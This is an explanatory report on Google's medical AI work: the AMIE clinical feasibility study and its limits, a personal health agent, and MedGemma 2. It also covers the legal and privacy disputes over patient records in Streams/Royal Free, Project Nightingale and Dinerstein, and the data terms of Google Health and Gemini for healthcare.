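The Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, or AMIE, interviews a patient by text and suggests possible diagnoses. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Google's researchers compared it with primary care doctors in 159 scenarios played by trained actors. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 points, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. A later simulation, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, covered several visits per patient and found AMIE's treatment plans no worse than the doctors'. AMIE's advantage at the first visit narrowed at later ones.

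*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tried AMIE with real patients. From April to November 2025, 100 adults at a Boston primary care practice chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE kept a running summary, a list of possible diagnoses and a note of missing information, and used these to choose its next question. The patient's doctor or nurse practitioner received the transcript and a summary before the visit. In October 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the study's publication in *The Lancet*.

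A physician watched every chat, with instructions to stop it if the patient was at risk, became very distressed or asked to end it. No one had to stop any of the 100 chats. By the same calculation as before, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

The preprint does, however, describe three cases in which supervising physicians stepped in to help. In one, the physician corrected AMIE's claim that a patient's past operation was still to come. In another, the physician checked for a possible emergency, and in the third, the physician explained when to seek emergency care. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reported that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats.

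Two patients missed their appointments, leaving 98 for analysis. AMIE listed the final diagnosis among its first seven suggestions in 88 cases, and its first suggestion was right in 55. Physicians who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as good overall as those of the clinic's staff, although the staff's plans were more practical and cost-effective.

This time the researchers controlled for length by cutting both lists of diagnoses to the same number of items, and they put the plans into a common format. Raters still identified the source correctly in 59 per cent of cases, so the blinding was decent but perhaps incomplete.

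Another problem with the accuracy figures is that the clinic's staff could read AMIE's suggestions before making their own diagnosis. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE was marked against a clinician's judgement that it may have influenced. AMIE tended to be more accurate in those cases, though the illnesses may also have been simpler. The 46 cases confirmed by a test are better evidence, and AMIE's accuracy remained high in them.

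The patients were also a selected group who spoke English, had a computer and had already been through the clinic's own check for emergencies. Brodeur and colleagues excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints, but two such cases got through because the patients wanted to discuss something other than the reason on file. Clinicians routinely face such surprises, which exams don't include.

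The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AMIE made anyone healthier. It did not show that AMIE saved doctors time either. A physician sat through every chat and then spoke to the patient to correct any errors, and in 16 of the 60 staff surveys, respondents reported having no chance to read AMIE's material before the appointment.

### The personal health agent and MedGemma 2

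Google has also studied AI advice for people outside the clinic. *SymptomAI* (Breda and Sunshine, 2026) is a national-scale study of symptom checking. In *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that draws on wearable devices, blood tests and questionnaires. One part analyses the data, another supplies medical knowledge and a third acts as a health coach.

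In *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, Diaz (2026) reported safety gaps in 17 per cent of the health summaries that the agent's medical-knowledge part had written for 30 people. Five clinicians read the summaries and judged the potential for harm to be absent or minimal in 83 per cent, mild in 15 per cent and moderate to severe in 2 per cent.

These percentages must count individual ratings, because two per cent of 30 summaries is less than one summary. If every clinician rated every summary, there were 150 ratings, and about three were in the worst group. The clinicians judged what might happen if someone relied on a summary, and the study did not report actual injuries. An earlier version, *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025), included a note that it did not describe any current or planned product.

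The same study offers unusually direct evidence that exam scores can miss differences in how useful clinicians find a model. On more than 2,000 multiple-choice questions, the medical-knowledge part scored 83.6 per cent, compared with 81.8 per cent for the Gemini model underneath it. Yet clinicians rated 65 per cent of its summaries useful or very useful, compared with 30 per cent for plain Gemini.

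With MedGemma 2, released on 3 December 2026, Google returned to models trained specifically for medicine. The model can read electronic health records and medical literature, according to Hughes's *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers* (2026). Its small version scores 82.3 per cent on MedQA, up from 69.1 per cent for its predecessor, as Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026) reported. The increase does not show how much the medical training helped, because part of it may come from the newer general model underneath, Gemma 4.

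The more important difference from Med-PaLM 2 is that MedGemma 2 is open. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) explained that developers can run it on their own servers or on offline devices. A hospital can therefore test it on its own records and look for failures before any doctor depends on it. This testing will be necessary because a hospital cannot predict from an exam score or a study of 98 patients in Boston how a tool built on MedGemma 2 will perform on its own wards.

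## The patient-data questions Google inherited

A hospital that runs MedGemma 2 on its own servers does not have to send Google any patient records. In three earlier projects, hospitals sent records to Google or DeepMind, and the resulting disputes continued after Google dissolved its health division in 2021.

These disputes tend to mix four questions: whether a hospital could lawfully share its records, whether patients knew, whether Google could use the data for its own products, and whether it could identify people in records the hospital called anonymous. Answering one doesn't settle the others. US law, for example, lets a hospital share identifiable records with a contractor without telling patients.

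### Streams and the Royal Free

DeepMind built Streams with Royal Free London, a National Health Service (NHS) trust that runs several London hospitals. The app checked test results for signs of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and sent an alert to a clinician's phone. Royal Free London said the app used a simple decision tree common across the NHS, not AI. The trust's nurses reported that it saved them about two hours a day.

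The trust signed a data agreement with Google on 29 September 2015 and transferred the records in October, according to the Court of Appeal's *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024). The records covered about 1.6 million people, most of whom had attended the trust's hospitals or had blood tests at its laboratories in the previous five years. They identified the patients, and some included free-text notes by staff. A live feed added more records until 29 September 2017. Patients did not know about the transfer when it happened, and nobody asked for their consent.

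The trust relied on implied consent, which lets NHS staff assume that patients agree to the sharing of their records for their own treatment, or "direct care". But DeepMind first used the records to test the app's safety, before any clinician was using it to treat patients. In February 2017 the National Data Guardian, who advises the NHS on confidentiality, said implied consent was an "inappropriate legal basis" for this use. The campaign group medConfidential had complained to her and to the data protection regulator in June 2016 (medConfidential, *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law*, 2017). The trust did not use the legal procedure for sharing confidential records without consent in specific circumstances.

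On 3 July 2017 the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. The commissioner said in the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) that patients "would not have reasonably expected" this use of their records. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the trust had also failed to show that it needed to hand over 1.6 million records for a safety test. The law firm Lewis Silkin noted that patients could not object to something they did not fully know about. The ICO asked the trust for a proper legal basis, a privacy impact assessment and an independent audit, but did not fine it.

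The number of patients whose records DeepMind used in the tests is still disputed. Google's witness said 200 to 300, while lawyers for the patients argued that it was all 1.6 million. The High Court accepted the lower figure, and the Court of Appeal did not need to decide. The lower figure doesn't help show that the transfer was proportionate, because it means the trust transferred the records of at least 5,000 people for each person whose data the tests used. A working kidney alert needs a large store of past results, because any patient might be admitted and staff need earlier results for comparison, but this justifies the transfer better for the live service than for the tests.

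### Who was responsible, and what the contract allowed

The ICO ruled against the trust and not DeepMind, because the trust was legally in charge of the data and DeepMind was its "data processor", a contractor acting on instructions. DeepMind's Suleyman and King (2017) emphasised this point in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, and also admitted that DeepMind had thought of its work as technology for clinicians and neglected its accountability to patients and the public: "We got that wrong, and we need to do better."

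The 2015 agreement gave Google and DeepMind more freedom than the word "processor" suggests. The Court of Appeal noted that they could use the data for purposes beyond direct care, including developing capabilities that might help them commercially. In October 2015 they applied for ethics approval for a machine-learning project to predict when patients would deteriorate. They got approval the next month but, according to their evidence, did not pursue the project.

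DeepMind and the trust replaced the agreement in 2016. The law firm Linklaters audited Streams in 2018 and found that the new agreement let DeepMind use patient information only to provide the app. This doesn't contradict the court's account, which concerned the earlier agreement. Linklaters also concluded that the earlier testing had not breached patients' confidentiality, but the National Data Guardian still did not accept that testing counted as direct care.

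In July 2019 the ICO said it had "no further outstanding concerns" about how Streams was then processing data. Two months later the trust replaced its DeepMind agreements with ones with Google Health UK. Digital Health's *Royal Free* (2018) reported that when the move to Google was announced, the trust promised that "nothing will change without our consent".

According to Olsen's *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams*, Google said it had decided to close Streams before the 2021 breakup. The Royal Free stopped using it to detect kidney injury around November 2019 and had stopped using it altogether by 31 January 2023.

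### Why Prismall lost

Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people. He first relied on data protection law, but dropped that case after the UK Supreme Court rejected a similar claim about iPhone tracking in *Lloyd v Google*. He then sued for misuse of private information.

In England, one person can bring this kind of claim for a group only if everyone in it has the "same interest". Both sides agreed that each of the 1.6 million people therefore needed a realistic chance of winning. The judges had to consider the weakest possible claimant, such as someone who went to hospital with a suspected broken leg, learned it was only bruised, and posted the whole story on social media. That person could not reasonably expect the same facts to stay private, so the claim failed for everyone.

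Mrs Justice Heather Williams struck out the claim on 19 May 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Prismall's appeal on 11 December 2024. Neither ruling cleared Google, and the appeal judges said that individual patients might still sue successfully if the deadline for doing so had not passed. They also wrote that Google had used large quantities of patient data "for its own commercial purposes" without patients' knowledge or consent.

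5 Essex Chambers' *End of the road for representative information law claims* (2025) concluded that such group claims were probably no longer viable in information law. Few patients are likely to pay for a lawsuit over a small individual loss, so Google faces less legal risk in practice than the court's reasoning alone suggests.

### Project Nightingale

On 11 November 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was collecting identifiable records on millions of Ascension's patients, and that neither the patients nor their doctors had been told. The legal basis was HIPAA, which allows hospitals to give records to a contractor without patients' consent if a contract limits what the contractor may do.

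The Office for Civil Rights at the US health department opened an inquiry within days. It wanted to know more about "this mass collection" of records and what it meant for privacy under HIPAA, according to PYMNTS's *Google Denies Allegations About Health Data Amid Gov Inquiry*. Google later developed the project's search tool into Care Studio.

Google mainly defended how it used the data. Feinberg, then head of Google Health, said staff had patient information only to build a search tool for Ascension, and that none of it went into Google's AI research. Thomas Kurian, Google Cloud's chief executive, said the company kept the data in a separate encrypted space and did not "sell, share or otherwise combine" it with other data. If Google kept to this, it could not have linked a patient's diagnosis to their search history, but patients could still have been unaware that Google had their records.

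Google was less consistent about who could see the records. PYMNTS reported that Google said only Ascension employees had access, but the same article quoted Feinberg on the patient information Google's own staff held. 9to5Google (2019) reported that Google later described the project as essentially moving Ascension's records to the cloud. That made the project sound like ordinary storage, although Feinberg had already described staff using the records to develop new software.

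### Dinerstein and anonymous records

In 2017 the University of Chicago and its medical centre began a research partnership with Google to predict hospital readmissions and other medical events. The university gave Google "de-identified" records of all adults treated at its hospital from 1 January 2010 to 30 June 2016, according to the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. Because the partnership began later, these patients could not have known about it when they were treated.

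Matt Dinerstein, who had been an inpatient in June 2015, argued that Google could work out whose records they were by using what it knew about people from other sources (Morgan Lewis, *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected*, 2023). The university had removed names but left in dates of treatment. If someone's phone spent three nights at the hospital, for example, Google could look for a record with the same admission and discharge dates.

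HIPAA does not restrict the sharing of fully de-identified records. It also lets researchers use records that keep dates if they agree by contract not to identify anyone. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, so Dinerstein relied on Illinois law. His claims included consumer fraud, breach of contract and intrusion on privacy, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *Dinerstein v. Google*.

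The district court dismissed the case on 4 September 2020. On 11 July 2023 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal, but on the grounds that Dinerstein lacked standing, according to the docket on PacerMonitor. To have standing, a plaintiff must show a real or imminent injury. Bloomberg Law's *Google's AI Health Predictions Project Beats Privacy Challenge* (2023) reported that the judges found no such injury because the university had removed identifying details from the records.

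The appeals court therefore did not rule on whether the sharing was lawful or whether Google could identify the patients. A patient whom Google had identified would have a stronger case, but patients have almost no way to find out whether a company has identified them from their records.

| Question | Streams | Project Nightingale | University of Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the sharing lawful? | Not for testing, the ICO found | Google said it complied with HIPAA; a federal agency inquired | The appeals court did not decide |
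| Did patients know? | No | No, the Journal reported | Not when they were treated |
| Could Google use the data for its own products? | The 2015 agreement allowed wider uses; by 2018 the terms did not | Google said no | It used the data to develop predictive models |
| Could Google identify anonymous records? | Not at issue, since the records identified patients | Not the main issue, since Google had identifiable records | The central allegation, which no court tested |

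### What this means for Med-PaLM 2

Fine-tuning Med-PaLM 2 took only sets of questions and no hospital records, so none of the three disputes applies to that stage.

The model's earlier training is harder to judge, because Google did not disclose all the text it used to train PaLM 2. Text from the web can include medical details that patients posted or someone leaked. Outsiders also cannot rule out that Google used records from Ascension or the Royal Free, though the lack of disclosure is not evidence that it did.

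The issue in Dinerstein's lawsuit applies more directly to MedLM, because Google said it trained MedLM partly on de-identified private data. To judge the risk, an outsider would need to know who removed the identifiers, which details remained, and whether Google could match those details with other information.

Google answered Senator Warner's letter about the hospital tests by saying that customers kept control of their data. Royal Free London had similarly said that it "remained in control of all patient data at all times" with Streams. The ICO accepted that the trust was in charge but found that it had not properly informed patients. Google's statement therefore makes the hospitals responsible for the data, and if the contracts match it, they should stop Google from reusing the data freely. The statement does not show whether any patient knew that a hospital was testing Med-PaLM 2 on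 their records.

### From Fitbit to Google Health

When the European Commission approved Google's purchase of Fitbit on 17 December 2020, it set ten-year conditions on how Google could use data for its own products. For users in the European Economic Area, Google may not use health and wellness data from Fitbit and other wearables for advertising, and must store it separately from advertising data. It must also let these users refuse to share it with other Google services. The Commission can extend the advertising ban by up to ten more years.

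The Fitbit app became Google Health in May 2026. Google's *FAQs on privacy* (2026) repeats the promise not to use Fitbit users' health and wellness data for Google Ads, without limiting it to Europe. The page lists medical records as a separate category, so the promise does not clearly cover a lab result that someone uploads. Google's health site says more broadly that the company does not use "your health data" to target advertising, which presumably includes uploaded lab results. Google can still tailor some promotions for its own products to how people use their devices and the app.

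The other main terms are:

- **Legal protection:** When US patients upload medical records or ask a provider to send them, HIPAA no longer protects the copy that Google holds.
- **AI coach:** Users must opt in to Google Health Coach, which can then use all the health data in their account, including reproductive health data. Synced medical records also require a paid subscription.
- **Training:** Google does not train the underlying AI models on conversations in the app unless the user separately agrees. It may train AI models on medical records that users donate for research.
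- **Human review:** Staff may read a conversation if the user sends feedback about it, along with related health data. They may also read conversations from users who agreed to research use, after steps to remove identifying details.

Users learn far more from these terms than the Royal Free's patients were told in 2015, but the terms also make users responsible for protecting themselves. A patient who syncs a record gives up HIPAA's protections for Google's copy, which a hospital cannot do by clicking a button. According to Google's help page, turning off a feature does not delete the data it collected, so users have to delete that separately.

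Independent critics have focused on users' control over their data. Bhatia (2026), in *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love*, complained that the app's AI remembers too much and gives users too little control. Bonnett (2026), in *Is Your Fitbit Air Health Data Secure?*, warned that other apps may keep their own copies of data users share with them, and that employers' wellness programmes may receive activity summaries. Google's promises do not bind those apps. Bonnett also wrote that makers of wearables can legally sell the data. HIPAA does not prevent such sales, but other laws may, including the EU's data protection rules.

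In October 2026 Google announced a partnership with Flo, a period and pregnancy tracking app, and plans to connect it to Google Health. The two companies had earlier agreed to pay $56 million to settle a lawsuit accusing Flo of sharing users' intimate data with Google and others. The settlement, which is not a finding of guilt, explains why a journalist immediately asked Google about privacy. Part of Google's reply is in the headline of a TechRadar article, *'Google Health Coach onboarding incorporates explicit consent'*. Consent is a good answer to concerns about whether users know how their data is used, provided they understand that the coach can also draw on everything else in their account.

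### Gemini for healthcare

On 10 November 2026 Google Cloud announced Gemini for healthcare, an AI agent for hospitals and insurers. *Introducing Gemini for healthcare* (Kurian, 2026) described the need for a "secure, governed" layer to coordinate work across patient records, claims systems and administrative tools. The agent can summarise a patient's records, check insurance cover and prepare prior authorisations, the approvals that insurers require before some treatments. For now it can read patient records but not change them, according to *Google launches Gemini for healthcare* (Gioino, 2026). *Google Cloud debuts Gemini for healthcare* (Hughes, 2026) reported that the agent is available only in preview.

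HIPAA covers hospitals, insurers and the contractors that handle records for them, so the same lab result can have federal protection when Google handles it for a hospital and lose it in a consumer app. Calling the records "secure" and "governed" does not specify how Google may use them. As with Ascension, Google's contracts with its customers determine whether it may learn from the records, and patients do not sign those contracts.

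The new difficulty is how much the agent can search. One launch customer, Highmark Health, owns both an insurer and a hospital network. Hospitals already send insurers records to get treatments approved, but staff have to find and select them, which takes time and limits how much they send. An agent can search everything it has permission to open. HIPAA generally requires hospitals to give insurers only the minimum information needed for payment, so hospitals will have to decide how much of a patient's history the agent may read to get one scan approved.
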